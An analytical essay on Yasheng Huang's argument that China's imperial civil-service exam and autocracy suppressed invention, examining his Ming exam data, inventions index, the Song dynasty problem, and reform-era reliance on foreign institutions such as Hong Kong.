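# Yasheng Huang on openness, autocracy and Chinese innovation

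## What Huang argues about scale, scope and the imperial exam

Yasheng Huang is a professor of economics and management at MIT's Sloan School. Huang's earlier book, *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2008), contrasted an entrepreneurial rural China with a state-controlled urban one. Yale University Press published Huang's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* in August 2023. EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology. The book traces the last three to the Keju, the written exam Chinese emperors used to choose officials from the late sixth century until 1905. Huang wants to explain why China led Europe in metallurgy, shipbuilding and navigation, often by centuries, and then stagnated, and why it advanced again very fast under one-party rule after 1978.

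Huang's explanation rests on the concepts of "scale" and "scope". Scale means uniformity. Huang illustrates it with a factory making a million identical nails, but the term also covers a state's ability to apply one policy, curriculum or research budget across a whole country. Scope means difference in opinion, belief, ethnicity, organisation or centre of power. In The China Project's podcast interview *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Huang told Kaiser Kuo that a country needs both, but that more of one often means less of the other.

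An invention is a new device or method, while innovation is bringing it into wide commercial use. A society can be good at one and poor at the other. Huang's historical evidence concerns inventions, but the modern examples, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are mostly cases of innovation, so findings about invention do not necessarily apply to them.

The argument has four premises:

1. The imperial exam made educated thought uniform and absorbed the country's talent into the state.
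2. Invention needs scope as well as scale.
3. China's success in the reform era, which Huang dates from 1978 to 2018, rested on scope that it obtained through foreign ties.
4. Xi Jinping is removing that scope, so innovation will slow.

Huang does not say that autocracies cannot innovate. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor (2023), Huang described reform-era China as having both scale, from state funding and a huge skilled workforce, and scope, from foreign capital, universities and business models. Huang also thinks the Chinese economy beat the Soviet one partly because Chinese regions competed with each other while the centre kept political control. Huang considers too much scope harmful and cites India as an example. Huang also blames a lack of scale for American disagreement over climate change, guns and masks, and for weak basic schooling and health care.

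Huang calls finding the right balance between scale and scope "a bit of a guesswork". This is a weakness in the theory, because if nobody can say in advance how much scope is enough, any country that does well can be said afterwards to have had the right amount. The theory can be tested only where someone can observe scope separately from success, for example by looking at which ideas people could publish or which organisations they could found. The imperial exam is Huang's main case of scope visibly disappearing.

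### How the exam worked

Chinese rulers had tested candidates for office long before the Keju. Under the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE), the test was largely an oral interview, irregular and without a settled curriculum, and candidates first needed a recommendation. The Sui dynasty made the exam systematic and reduced the role of recommendations. Huang dates the change to 587, but the record is unclear, and Zhang and Zheng (2023) note in *Intergenerational mobility through inhabited meritocracy* that many writers start from 605. A century later Wu Zetian, China's only female emperor, brought in more men from below the nobility and raised the prestige of the final round. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, paid for about 2,300 tuition-free schools, for some 2,400 administrative units, to prepare boys for the exam.

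By the Ming dynasty, the exam ran every three years in three tiers. Provincial exams came first, in August, with a fixed quota of passes. Those who passed went to Beijing the following February for the metropolitan exam. Guards searched each man on entry, and he sat in a doorless cell under watch until the exam ended. Officials replaced his name with a number, and 200 to 300 copyists rewrote the scripts so that no examiner could recognise the handwriting. Around 300 men usually passed. In March they sat the palace exam, a one-day essay on a question from the emperor. This round was not anonymous, and nobody failed it. It determined the final ranking, and a high rank usually brought a more promising first post.

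In *The exam that broke society*, Huang draws on the historian Benjamin Elman and writes that about a million men regularly took the qualifying tests under the Ming, of whom about 400 reached the last round. Only 4 per cent of candidates passed at the provincial level.

The exam initially covered a range of subjects but narrowed over time. After the Song dynasty (960–1279), it relied increasingly on the Confucian classics, which ran to about 400,000 characters, and candidates had to fill in missing words from memory. The Mongol Yuan dynasty then restricted the syllabus to one school of commentary, the Neo-Confucianism of Zhu Xi, which strongly emphasized obedience to the ruler. The Ming added the "eight-legged essay", which had eight set sections and rules for how many phrases each contained and how many sentences had to be in matched pairs.

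Several of the emperors who built the exam system were not Confucians themselves, and Huang conjectures that they chose Confucianism for administrative reasons. Interviews and references work for a few hundred applicants, but marking exams in large numbers requires questions with settled answers and a text long enough to distinguish between candidates. By Huang's count, the pre-Han Confucian texts run to 11,184 paragraphs, against 1,783 for Legalism and 1,161 for Daoism. If he is right, Chinese official thought started to become uniform partly because the state had so many exams to mark.

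### From the exam to less invention

Huang argues that this system led to technological decline in several ways, one of which was by shaping habits of mind. Boys began memorising between the ages of three and five, and for most this was their first contact with the world beyond the family. They learned that right answers come from an authority and that asking probing questions brought no reward. This would have affected the many who failed the exam as much as the few who passed.

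Huang also blames the exam for a loss of talent. A man could sit it repeatedly, and among 11,706 Ming candidates the average age on passing the final stage was 32. Gui Youguang failed at the provincial level six times, passed at 34, earned the top degree at 59 and died at 65. Huang argues that people who spent decades this way had little energy left for studying nature or developing new ideas, and that neither commerce nor technical work could offer comparable prestige.

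The third route is political. Huang calls China "a state without a society". By this he means that imperial China had merchants, monks and plenty of readers, but they lacked organisations with their own money and rules. There were no merchant guilds like those of western Europe, no church with independent finances and no equivalent of Britain's Royal Society. The Donglin Academy, a private discussion forum founded in 1111, lapsed with its founders. Scholars revived it in 1604, but it turned into a political faction, and court eunuchs crushed it within 21 years. Huang contrasts Henry VIII, who had to fight the Pope to end a marriage, with the Wanli emperor (reigned 1573–1620), who met serious resistance only over the choice of an heir, and only from his own officials.

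Britain and the United States also introduced civil service exams, but without any such result. Huang attributes this to timing. When the US Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, which took federal appointments away from the parties, the country already had courts, a legislature, churches and large private firms, all competing with the government for able people. China introduced its exam before any rival had grown strong enough to compete.

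In Conversations with Tyler's *Yasheng Huang on the Development of the Chinese State* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen challenged a weak point in the argument. An exam may draw off some clever people, he said, but it leaves a great many behind, so why did they not build a civil society? Huang replied that even people far down the social pyramid aspired to pass the exam, and that it had homogenised those most likely to come up with a new religion or a new way of organising politics. He called this a plausible explanation and said the book had not quite put it that way. The explanation shifts the emphasis from absorbed talent to uniform thought, and it assumes that the people best at memorising the classics were also the most likely to invent things. Some surely were, but a craftsman did not need a degree to improve a loom or a furnace, and Huang offers no direct evidence on how many such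 people the exam diverted.

Kuo also objected that custom allowed ministers to remonstrate with the emperor. Huang accepted that the custom existed but thought it nearly useless, because it protects critics only under a tolerant ruler, when they need protection least. *Noble No More* (Chen, Fan and Zhichen Huang, 2023) gives this some support. It follows the careers of 5,353 bureaucrats between 265 and 1644 and finds that elites of the exam era were more exposed to extralegal purges, and lived shorter lives, than their predecessors. The exam had removed the nobility that once checked the throne. This result fits Yasheng Huang's picture of unchecked power, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* that emperors often executed ministers who disagreed with them before the Keju, whereas afterwards such ministers typically resigned.

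### The study of Ming candidates

The best statistical evidence for this part of the argument comes from *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2022), by Huang and Clair Yang, a political economist at the University of Washington. Using records of 12,752 candidates from the Ming dynasty, they tested whether political connections or family wealth predicted performance at each level of the exam. They measured connections by the father's official position and wealth by the candidate's number of wives, including concubines.

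Huang and Yang found no detectable effect of family background in the first two levels, where marking was anonymous. In the palace exam, where the examiners knew each candidate's identity, richer candidates did worse. Huang and Yang interpret this as political control. An emperor had reason to keep high office from men whose land or money gave them an independent power base, and the fairness of the first two levels kept everyone else competing for his favour.

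Huang uses the number of wives to measure wealth, which is an odd choice. Huang defends it on the grounds that concubinage cost money and the candidate records contain nothing on landholding, and says critics should bring better data. Zhang and Zheng, who used the same measure, call it "by no means an ideal proxy". Candidates in their sample had an average of 1.17 wives and concubines, so most must have had exactly one, and among those the measure does not distinguish a great landowner's son from a modest farmer's. Kuo joked that men with several wives had other things to do than study, but that would have hurt them in the anonymous rounds too, and there is no clear sign that it did.

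Zhang and Zheng almost certainly analysed nearly the same people as Huang and Yang, so their results are not quite an independent confirmation. They used a Harvard biographical database of 14,116 records. Removing exams with missing ages or rankings left 12,752, exactly Huang and Yang's number. Zhang and Zheng then dropped another 325 with incomplete family details, leaving 12,427 men who passed 46 exams between 1400 and 1580. Their paper adds a sense of how large the effect is.

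| Family characteristic | Metropolitan exam (anonymous) | Palace exam (names known) |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional wife or concubine | −0.4 points, not significant | −1.5 points |
| High office held over several generations | +1.2 points, not significant | +8.5 points |

The points run from 0 for the lowest-ranked man in a year to 100 for the highest, and the comparison group in the second row is families that had no such influence. In a class of 300, an extra wife or concubine was associated with a fall of four or five places in the palace exam. The margins of error around the two wealth estimates overlap, so the difference between the rounds is less clear than "no effect" and "negative effect" suggest. Sons of established official families gained about 25 places. Regional ties also helped. *Favoritism in Meritocracy* reports that Ming candidates from the same prefecture or province as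 a grand secretary, one of the emperor's senior ministers, were more likely to place in the higher tiers of the palace exam, while the grand secretaries had limited influence on the metropolitan round.

So the palace exam worked against wealthy families and in favour of officials' families. That is compatible with an emperor rewarding families who depended on the throne, but harder to reconcile with the idea that the exam broke up inherited position. Money could also buy office directly. By Huang and Yang's own figures, 20 to 40 per cent of officials in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries had bought their posts, while 50 to 70 per cent had come through the exam.

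A bigger limitation is that the database includes only men who passed. It can show that wealth did not improve a man's rank among them, but not that a poor boy was as likely as a rich one to pass. Even among those who passed, men with brothers in the state schools tended to do better in the anonymous round. Huang has sometimes spoken as though the finding covered the exam since the sixth century, but the data are entirely from the Ming. They also include nothing about invention, and the same is true of the larger project that followed. *The Political Economy of China's Imperial Examination System* (Wang and Yang 2025) used records of more than 70,000 examinees and a panel of 112 historical polities to study social mobility and political stability. This research helps to show how the exam strengthened emperors. Judging whether the exam also reduced invention requires knowing when Chinese invention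 declined, which Huang has tried to date with a database of historical inventions.

### Literacy and geography

Huang concedes that the exam had considerable benefits. It spread literacy well beyond those who passed, since mothers had to read well enough to start teaching their sons at three or four. In a summary of *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Huang credits the exam with fostering literacy, numeracy and a work ethic across East Asia, and so with part of the region's modern growth. The effect seems to have lasted, as a 2020 study that Huang cites found that each doubling of successful candidates per 10,000 people in the Ming and Qing periods was associated with 6.9 per cent more years of schooling in 2010. Huang told ChinaTalk that manufacturing benefits in particular, because nobody can mass-produce shoes or solar panels if workers' skills vary too much.

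Huang argues that literacy spurs growth and makes people more questioning only where ideas, firms and states already compete. He uses this to explain why the skills the exam produced did not bring growth until the twentieth century, and why reading did not have the effect in China that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues it had in Protestant Europe. Protestants read in their own vernaculars, whereas Keju candidates memorised the classical language of the court. Demand also mattered, because a bureaucracy needs tens of thousands of educated people and a commercial economy needs millions. East Asia's economies grew rapidly once they had the markets and foreign trade to use these skills.

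The answer is coherent, but it uses one institution to explain both stagnation and growth, depending on scope. Comparing China with its neighbours could test it. Huang told Conversations with Tyler that Korea and Vietnam ran looser versions of the exam, and that Japan gave its version up around the twelfth or thirteenth century and was the first in the region to modernise. Japan fits the argument well, but it is only one country and differs from China in many other ways.

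Kuo also questioned the direction of causation. He argued that the North China Plain is large, fertile and free of the mountain ranges and forests that divided Europe, so a large unified state was likely to form there anyway and would then need something like the Keju to run it. Huang agreed with much of this, but said that what needs explaining is how so large a country became so uniform and stayed autocratic for so long, rather than its size. India and the United States are also continental in size, yet they have remained diverse.

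Chinese history gives Huang a stronger reply than India does. China was divided for most of the period between 220 and 580 and mostly united after the Sui, but the plain did not change, so terrain alone cannot explain the shift. However, the Han had held the same territory together for about four centuries without the Keju, so the exam was not necessary for unity. Kuo's geography and Huang's exam may well have worked together, with the plain making a large state likely and the exam making it durable and uniform. In that case, premise 1 would still hold as a claim about uniformity, but the exam would explain less of the empire's existence.

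## The evidence from Chinese inventions before 1900

Joseph Needham, a British biochemist turned historian, spent decades documenting what China had invented before Europe. He also asked why China lost its lead, which historians call the Needham question. His own wording, quoted in a letter in Inference, is about science. He asked why "the mathematization of hypotheses about Nature" took off only in the West, at the time of Galileo. Huang asks about technology instead. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025) presents the puzzle as why China's early technical lead did not produce an industrial revolution. Caixin's *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Occur in China* (2022) points out that people often treat these two questions as one. They need not have the same answer, since craftsmen can improve a pump without a theory of mechanics.

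Huang dates the start of China's technological decline to the late sixth century. Scholars usually place the decline in the sixteenth or seventeenth century, about a thousand years later. Huang told The China Project that Needham's graph of the decline came "out of his own mind" rather than from data, and that Needham's date really marks the rise of Western science.

If that is right, the two dates are compatible. Needham's date concerns China's position relative to Europe, while Huang's concerns the rate at which China added new inventions. A country far ahead in 580 could slow down for centuries before anyone overtook it. But Huang's date rules out explanations that trace the start of the decline to the Ming or Qing, because he places it under the Sui.

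### The database and the index

Huang and several Chinese academics, with about 40 research assistants, spent six years building a database from two reference works. One was Needham's 27-volume *Science and Civilisation in China*. The other was a history of Chinese science and technology from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, probably the series that *Epitome of Research on the History of Science and Technology in China* (Dai 2019) compares with Needham's. The US and Chinese national science foundations rejected Huang's applications, so he raised the money privately. In a 2023 lecture at Jesus College, Cambridge, he said the database had 10,350 entries, dating from the fifth century BCE to the nineteenth century CE. Each entry has equal weight, whether it records gunpowder or a minor improvement to a loom.

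Huang uses these entries to calculate a Chinese Dynasty Inventiveness score. The score is the number of inventions in a dynasty divided by its population in millions, according to *A Civilization of Exams*, Lawfare's review of the book. Huang described the same calculation to ChinaTalk, and Yousuf and Garodia also describe it in *How China Uses Social Homogeneity to Build Autocracy*.

None of these accounts mentions dividing by the number of years a period lasted. If the index has no such adjustment, it favours long periods, because people had more time to invent things. The distortion would be severe for short periods but modest for the main comparison. The Han-Sui interregnum, when China was divided among rival states, lasted about 360 years, against 319 for the Song and 276 for the Ming. With equal populations and equal yearly rates of invention, the interregnum would score about 13 per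 cent above the Song and 30 per cent above the Ming just by lasting longer.

*Lessons of History* (2023), a summary from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), reports that Huang identifies a peak era from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE, with its highest point in the interregnum. He dates a first decline from the sixth century to the thirteenth and a second from the thirteenth to the twentieth.

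The ranking depends heavily on the population estimates, as an example with invented figures shows:

| Invented example | Inventions | Population | Inventions per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period A | 500 | 50 million | 10 |
| Period B | 900 | 100 million | 9 |
| Period A, with a corrected population | 500 | 60 million | 8.3 |

Period A comes first until someone finds another 10 million people, and then the order reverses.

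Huang calls the available population estimates "very complete", but the population during the interregnum is among the hardest to estimate. Han officials registered nearly 60 million people in 2 CE, and Jin officials registered only about 16 million in 280. War and disease killed many people in between, but many others had dropped off the tax registers, often because they lived under the protection of powerful landowners. Historians have to guess how many people went unregistered, and if they guess too low, the interregnum looks more inventive than it was. The audience at Jesus College suggested that problems with the population data might undermine the whole score.

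That audience also asked how population size relates to inventiveness. In the example, Period B produced 80 per cent more inventions than Period A but still scored lower. Dividing by population makes sense if twice as many people should produce twice as many inventions. But a country needs to invent printing only once, so the score may fall as the population grows even if people are no less creative. China's population grew several-fold between the Sui and the nineteenth century, which could account for part of the later decline in the score. Showing raw counts by century beside the scores would help settle how much.

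The count also depends on what Needham and the Chinese historians chose to record. Huang says he has "no independent capability to second-guess Needham". The Needham Research Institute lists further parts of Needham's series as still in preparation, so some fields are probably thinly covered. Far more documents survive from the Ming than from the fifth century, which probably biases the count towards later periods. The earlier periods still score higher, which supports Huang's argument.

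### Texts, Buddhism and state support

Huang also cites a measure of "textual richness" that another group of researchers built from digitised Chinese writings. It ranks eras by how many writers refer to their texts, and the interregnum comes first. The measure is useful because it relies on neither Needham nor population figures. But it favours older periods over the Ming and Qing, since writers have had longer to cite their texts. It also concerns literature and thought, so it is better evidence that the interregnum was intellectually lively than that it was technically inventive.

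Huang also finds that China was more inventive when Buddhism was more prevalent, a correlation that On Humans' *Live from London* (2024) lists among the themes of a talk he gave. He treats Buddhism as a sign of intellectual diversity because it competed with Confucianism. But Buddhism spread widely in China only once, so the correlation rests largely on one historical episode. Buddhism also remained strong well into the Tang, when invention was already declining by Huang's dating. Wu Zetian, who did much to promote the exam, was a Buddhist.

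Huang also measures state support by the share of inventors on the government payroll. He says this share was substantial, but that China still declined once diversity was gone. This is his main historical evidence that a strong state is not enough for innovation.

### The Song dynasty

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the most obvious problem for Huang's dating. Many people regard it as the most inventive period in Chinese history, and it came more than three centuries after the exam began. The Song also strengthened the exam. According to Lawfare, the Northern Song introduced partial anonymity, preparatory schooling and a fixed three-year cycle. Ilari Mäkelä, who hosts On Humans, raised this objection with Huang on ChinaTalk and cited the polymath Shen Kuo, whom some compare to Leonardo da Vinci.

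Huang conceded that the Song presents "a challenge to our thesis". He credits the dynasty with three of the "four great inventions": gunpowder, printing and the compass. (Many historians date gunpowder and woodblock printing to the Tang, but the Tang also came after the exam began.) His main reply is that the interregnum still ranks first when major inventions count for more. He has described giving the 100 most important inventions 50 or 100 times the weight of the others. This is a serious test, because with 10,350 entries, those 100 would then make up between a third and a half of the total.

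The result depends on who chooses the 100. Hua (2013), in *中国古代究竟有哪几项大发明?* ("Which were ancient China's great inventions?"), proposes criteria for grading inventions and lists 24. Hua also helps Huang's case by tracing the famous four to European writers such as Girolamo Cardano and Francis Bacon, who singled out printing, gunpowder and the compass for their effect on the modern world. The list was never a ranking of Chinese achievements, so the Song's reputation may owe something to what mattered later in Europe. Huang says the interregnum's advances included pure mathematics and other less well-known work. But mathematics is closer to Needham's question about science than to Huang's about technology, so it would be useful to see the ranking without it.

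Other historians see a different pattern. Dong (2015), in *中国科学传统及其世界意义* ("The Chinese scientific tradition and its significance for the world"), identifies three peaks in Chinese science and technology, in the Northern and Southern dynasties, the Northern Song and the late Ming. The first falls within Huang's interregnum, which fits his argument. The other two came while the exam was in place, and the late Ming peak came when it was most rigid. Dong blames the failure to modernise on political shocks, starting with the Jurchen conquest of northern China in 1127. Huang could reply that the late Ming peak resulted from foreign contact, since Jesuit missionaries were by then bringing European ideas to China, but the Northern Song peak is harder for him to explain.

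Mäkelä suggested that commerce might explain why the Song was inventive even as the exam expanded. Huang accepted that lively markets probably encouraged invention under the Song, but said that Chinese commerce always operated under political restrictions and could not have launched an industrial revolution alone. That may well be true, but the limits of commerce in bringing about industrialisation do not explain the Song's inventiveness.

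Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between invention and innovation. Economic historians' estimates of Chinese output per person tend to peak around the year 1000, under the Northern Song. A society can grow rich by spreading older inventions, even while it produces fewer new ones. Huang sometimes overlooks this distinction. When Tyler Cowen suggested on Conversations with Tyler that seventeenth-century China was economically level with western Europe, Huang disagreed, citing his inventions data. He also cited recent research on income, which is much better evidence of how the two economies compared.

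### War and the Five Dynasties

Kaiser Kuo of The China Project suggested that war, rather than diversity of thought, could explain the interregnum's high score. China's most inventive periods were also its most violent, and states at war want better weapons, ships and fortifications.

Huang did not deny the correlation, but he argued that war creates demand for inventions without guaranteeing their supply. He gave the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The war gave the government a reason to pay for the work, but the project also needed scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe and who could argue freely with one another. Huang and his co-authors planned to test the point by separating military from civilian inventions. If the interregnum was just as inventive in civilian fields, war could not be the whole explanation. Some inventions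 will be hard to classify, such as better iron, which can be used for both swords and ploughs.

Huang also pointed to the Five Dynasties, which Fitzgerald (2022) dates to 907–960. China broke up again and its rulers fought constantly, but Huang found no burst of invention. This counts against war as a sufficient cause, but equally against political division, which is part of Huang's own explanation. In what he called "a weaker defense", he suggested that the period may have been too short and that its thought had already become closed, unlike that of the interregnum.

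The first suggestion is better than he implied. If the index has no adjustment for length, the 53 years of the Five Dynasties would score only about a seventh as high as a 360-year period with the same population and yearly rate of invention, so they would look uninventive almost whatever people did. The second suggestion, that Chinese thought had already closed by 907, would make the achievements of the Song, which began in 960, even harder to explain.

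### Exam or empire

The Sui completed the reunification of China in 589, two years after Huang's date for the exam. A chart of national inventiveness over time cannot show whether the exam or reunification caused a decline that began in those years. Nor can it rule out other changes under the Sui and Tang, such as the loss of rival courts that would once have competed for skilled people. In the SCCEI lecture, Huang said the decline was correlated with, and "potentially" caused by, empire, political unity and ideological conformity together. The Max Planck Institute's summary is more specific and says the exam played "an important role" in the initial decline.

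Comparing periods helps a little, because unity and the exam did not always go together.

| Period | Political order | Keju | Inventiveness by Huang's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring States, to 221 BCE | Divided | None | Within the peak era |
| Han | United | None | Within the peak era |
| Han-Sui interregnum | Divided | None until the end | Highest |
| Tang | Mostly united | Small but growing | First decline |
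| Five Dynasties | Divided | In place | No burst |
| Song | Mostly united | Expanded | First decline, despite famous inventions |
| Ming | United | Three tiers, narrow syllabus | Second decline |

The Han is the most informative case because it was united and still belongs to the peak era. Harvard's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2024), the announcement of another talk by Huang, lists paper and the seismograph among China's great early inventions, and both date from the Han. So unity alone did not stop people inventing things, which favours the exam as an explanation. But the peak era covers a thousand years, and the Han's score may have been well below the interregnum's.

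The timing of the second decline also fits the idea that the exam reduced invention. The decline began in the thirteenth century, not long before the Yuan and Ming made the exam narrower and more rigid, which should have reduced invention further if the idea is right. But the Mongols conquered China in the same century, and that could have reduced invention for other reasons.

A better test would compare provinces within one empire. Provinces had different quotas for exam passes, so researchers could check whether invention fell further where more men studied for the exam. That would hold the emperor and national ideology constant, though richer provinces may have had more candidates and more inventors.

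Premise 2 also includes the claim that invention needs scale, which the index supports less well. Kuo said that he and Huang both regarded the Tang as a good balance of scale and scope, and Huang did not object. If balance matters, the Tang should have scored higher than the interregnum, when central power had collapsed, but it scored lower. Huang could answer that the interregnum's rival kingdoms were capable states and employed inventors, but that would mean scale does not require a large unified country. As it stands, the historical record gives some support to the claim that diversity helps invention and very little to the claim that China also needed a strong central state.

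### Reviews and the follow-up book

General reviewers liked the book. The Christian Science Monitor's *The secret to Chinese civilization's longevity* praised its "fresh insights and data" and called it a must-read, but noted that other historians place China's technological peak more than 700 years later than the book does. Lawfare's reviewer accepted the book's dating and applied its argument to Chinese education today.

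Academic reviewers have more reservations. Xiang Gao's *Book Review* (2024), for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, praises Huang's analysis of how the Communist Party motivates its officials but says he "tends to over-explain" Chinese history. Gao argues that quantitative history favours the few things it can measure and undervalues accident and other causes. That objection applies well to the Sui, when several things changed at once and Huang gives most of the credit to one. Gao also says Huang treats colonialism, the Japanese invasion and the revolution of 1949 as interruptions before China returned to its authoritarian norm. Yousuf and Garodia, writing in *Rising Asia Journal*, call the work on technology meticulous but expect scholars to criticise the book for preferring breadth to depth, a risk Huang acknowledges. None of these reviews examines how Huang's team built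 the database, which is the part of the argument that most needs checking.

Historians of Chinese science have long disagreed about whether the Needham question is worth asking. Hsia and Schäfer (2019), in *History of Science, Technology, and Medicine*, write that some researchers still work on it and others reject it. According to a review essay on *New Perspectives on Chinese History* and two other collections, scholars can set Needham's approach aside, and his explanation is easy to criticise as teleological, meaning that it treats European science as the goal of all history. According to the letter in *Inference*, Benjamin Elman and Nathan Sivin, two leading historians of Chinese science, took pains to show that the Chinese record was not a story of failure, even after 1600.

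Much of this criticism need not undermine Huang's count, because historians can reasonably ask when Chinese people invented more or less without assuming that they should have followed Europe. The criticism applies more strongly when he links the falling rate of invention to the absence of an industrial revolution, because no other civilisation outside Europe had one either, and most of them had no Keju.

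Huang and four co-authors are writing a second book, which addresses the Needham question directly. When he spoke to Kuo in 2023, they had finished about two of six chapters. The Sloan Foundation (2024) gave $50,000 towards the book, which it lists as *The Needham Question*, to be published by Princeton University Press. The book is due to cover the Song in detail, and the project now has a second dataset of inventions as well as the weighted measure. The Max Planck Institute still described the book as an ongoing project in September 2025. The Harvard announcement introduced the findings with "if valid", which is more cautious than Huang was in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, where he wrote that the Sui "holds the key" to the collapse of China's technological lead.

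## How China used foreign institutions after 1978, and what Xi changed

The Communist Party that governed China in 1978 allowed no independent courts, universities or press, so Huang's theory seems to predict weak innovation. Huang argues that China used foreign institutions instead. Its researchers worked in foreign universities and its entrepreneurs raised money under foreign law, which gave the country scope while the Party kept control at home.

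### Borrowed academic freedom

Scientific exchange began before the economy opened. Huang told The China Project he was surprised that China sent students to the United States before the two countries had diplomatic relations, and that it signed a scientific agreement with France before it had a law on joint ventures with foreign companies. According to China Daily, 52 students left Beijing for the United States under a 1978 memorandum. In January 1979, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement. The agreement has since led to nearly 100 protocols between government agencies, as Marina Yue Zhang (2024) notes in *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars*.

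Huang agrees with the common view that these exchanges train scientists, but he argues that they also let China borrow academic freedom. A scientist who moves from Tsinghua University in Beijing to MIT gains MIT's academic freedom, and China borrows part of it when she collaborates with colleagues at home. The Party had to concede little, because the freedom concerned research and stayed mostly abroad.

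MIT also offered better laboratories, more money and experienced supervisors, so Huang's examples do not show how much the freedom itself contributed. It would help to compare them with Chinese scientists who trained at equally well-funded institutes in less free countries.

### Hong Kong and Lenovo

Huang makes the commercial half of the argument in *How to Kill Chinese Dynamism* (Project Syndicate, 2023). He starts with the MIT historian of science Loren Graham, who showed that Russians pioneered lasers and many other technologies that did little for their economy. Graham blamed a lack of entrepreneurs. Huang says reform-era China avoided this problem partly because its entrepreneurs could use Hong Kong, which had secure property rights, the rule of law and a capital market that state banks did not dominate.

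His main example is the computer maker Lenovo. It started in 1984 under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that also provided its first funding. In 1988, it received HK$900,000 (about US$115,000) from China Technology, a Hong Kong firm, for a joint venture there. Lenovo made Hong Kong its legal home in 1993 and listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in 1994, and the listing paid for investments on the mainland.

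Huang writes that "statist Chinese finance was nowhere to be seen", but the Academy's money was state money. The 1988 sum was small, and Huang does not say who owned China Technology. That matters because many mainland state bodies ran companies in Hong Kong at the time. The 1994 listing is better evidence, because it gave Lenovo access to outside shareholders when the mainland's stock exchanges were only a few years old.

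Many other technology companies registered abroad. Huang says that Alibaba's holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands and Baidu's in the British Virgin Islands. He says that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, are registered in Hong Kong. He treats Tencent as an exception because it registered in Shenzhen, though Naspers, a South African media company, was an early backer. In fact, the parent companies of ByteDance, SenseTime and Tencent are all registered in the Cayman Islands. Hong Kong therefore looks less central than Huang suggests, but Tencent becomes another example of foreign registration.

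### Does registration abroad show dependence on foreign law?

Companies registered abroad partly because Chinese rules restricted foreign ownership of internet businesses. Founders who wanted foreign investors often set up an offshore parent and tied the Chinese business to it by contract. The investors held shares under foreign law, but the staff, licences and customers stayed in China.

An overseas domicile could do little to protect a company from Beijing. The ride-hailing company Didi, which Huang counts among the firms with one, listed in New York in June 2021, and within days Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. Foreign law mainly protected investors against founders and each other, which was still valuable because few people will fund a start-up if the founder can take it from them. The overseas registrations are therefore good evidence that Chinese firms depended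 on foreign capital, but weaker evidence that foreign courts shielded them from the state.

A bigger problem is that Huang counts so many different things as scope. Huawei is a Shenzhen company that never listed abroad, so he points to its work with French, British and American companies and a German camera maker. In the case of China's Covid health code, scope is the technology that Tencent and Alibaba supplied. For the 1980s, it includes a political system in which five different people held the five top posts. That division of power ended after 1989, but foreign ties grew, so Huang can still say that China had enough scope.

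Each of these claims is plausible. But if a foreign registration, a foreign partner, a private supplier or a divided leadership each counts as scope, almost any successful Chinese company had it. Testing the premise also requires looking at failures, such as industries that had similar state support but few foreign ties and did worse. Huang instead asks readers to imagine China with the same banks and engineers but no Hong Kong. Russian companies registered in Cyprus and listed in London, but Russia did not produce a technology sector like China's, so access to foreign law was clearly not enough by itself. Huang would probably agree, since he also credits China's skilled workforce and fast-growing market.

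### Rival explanations

Huang names two economists who disagree with him about this history. One is Keyu Jin, who wrote *The New China Playbook* (2023). According to Huang, Jin believes that China found its own development model and did not need Western-style courts and finance. Huang replies that China's leaders were willing to let entrepreneurs get around the state system, and that Jin mistakes this willingness for a virtue of the system.

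The two positions are closer than this suggests, because Jin could say that letting entrepreneurs leave was part of the Chinese model. They differ more about the future. Losing foreign institutions should slow innovation much more if those institutions, rather than China's own, were responsible for much of China's earlier innovation.

Eswar Prasad of Cornell University argued in 2019 that Hong Kong was no longer so important to China. Hong Kong's economy had been a fifth the size of China's in 1997 but only a thirtieth in 2018. Huang answers that nobody would call the US Constitution useless because it has no GDP. This is a good reply, since a small place can provide courts and a stock exchange for a large one. His supporting evidence is weaker. He says three leading biotech firms, BeiGene, WuXi AppTec and Zai Lab, are all registered in Hong Kong, but WuXi AppTec is a mainland company that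 listed there.

Zhang and Casas-Klett, replying to Huang in the South China Morning Post (*How China's unique value system underpins its prosperity and innovation*), accept that China needs greater liberalisation but say that its traditional values have supported innovation and will shape whatever comes next. They also doubt Huang's account of long decline, because China's population more than doubled under the Qing and its share of world output reached a third. But a country with twice as many people can produce more without becoming more inventive. Traditional values also changed far less between 1970 and 1990 than the economy did, so they cannot explain why growth took off when it did.

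The economic historian Debin Ma, who reviewed the book for the Taipei Times, is more sympathetic. He agrees that markets drove China's growth and that the retreat from reform led to the present stagnation. But he calls the historical part of the book ambitious, "if sometimes overly so", and says the conclusions from the inventions database may leave some historians "gasping for air".

Ma also disputes Huang's claim that the imperial exam decayed under the Qing, citing a large literature showing that the Manchu rulers refined it into an instrument of control. Huang compares the exam with the Party's use of GDP growth to judge local officials, but Ma objects that the exam selected people for office and did not measure how well they governed.

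Ma's most relevant criticism concerns the 1980s, which Huang admires for their open debate. China was then very poor, the state sector dominated the economy, and few people had foreign contacts. Growth took off after the 1989 crackdown, when political debate was more subdued. This is evidence against domestic political freedom as the main source of China's success. It fits better with Huang's claim about foreign ties, which grew in the same years.

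### What Xi changed

In ChinaTalk's *Why China Stopped Liberalizing*, Huang says that the leaders who took over in 1989 reversed the political reforms of the 1980s but left Deng's basic rules alone. Xi broke those rules. Across his interviews and essays, Huang lists these changes:

- China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi also dropped mandatory retirement for leaders.
- The Party stopped treating economic growth as its main aim.
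- The government cracked down on private companies and put more emphasis on industrial policy.
- The National Security Law of 2020 took away much of Hong Kong's legal autonomy.
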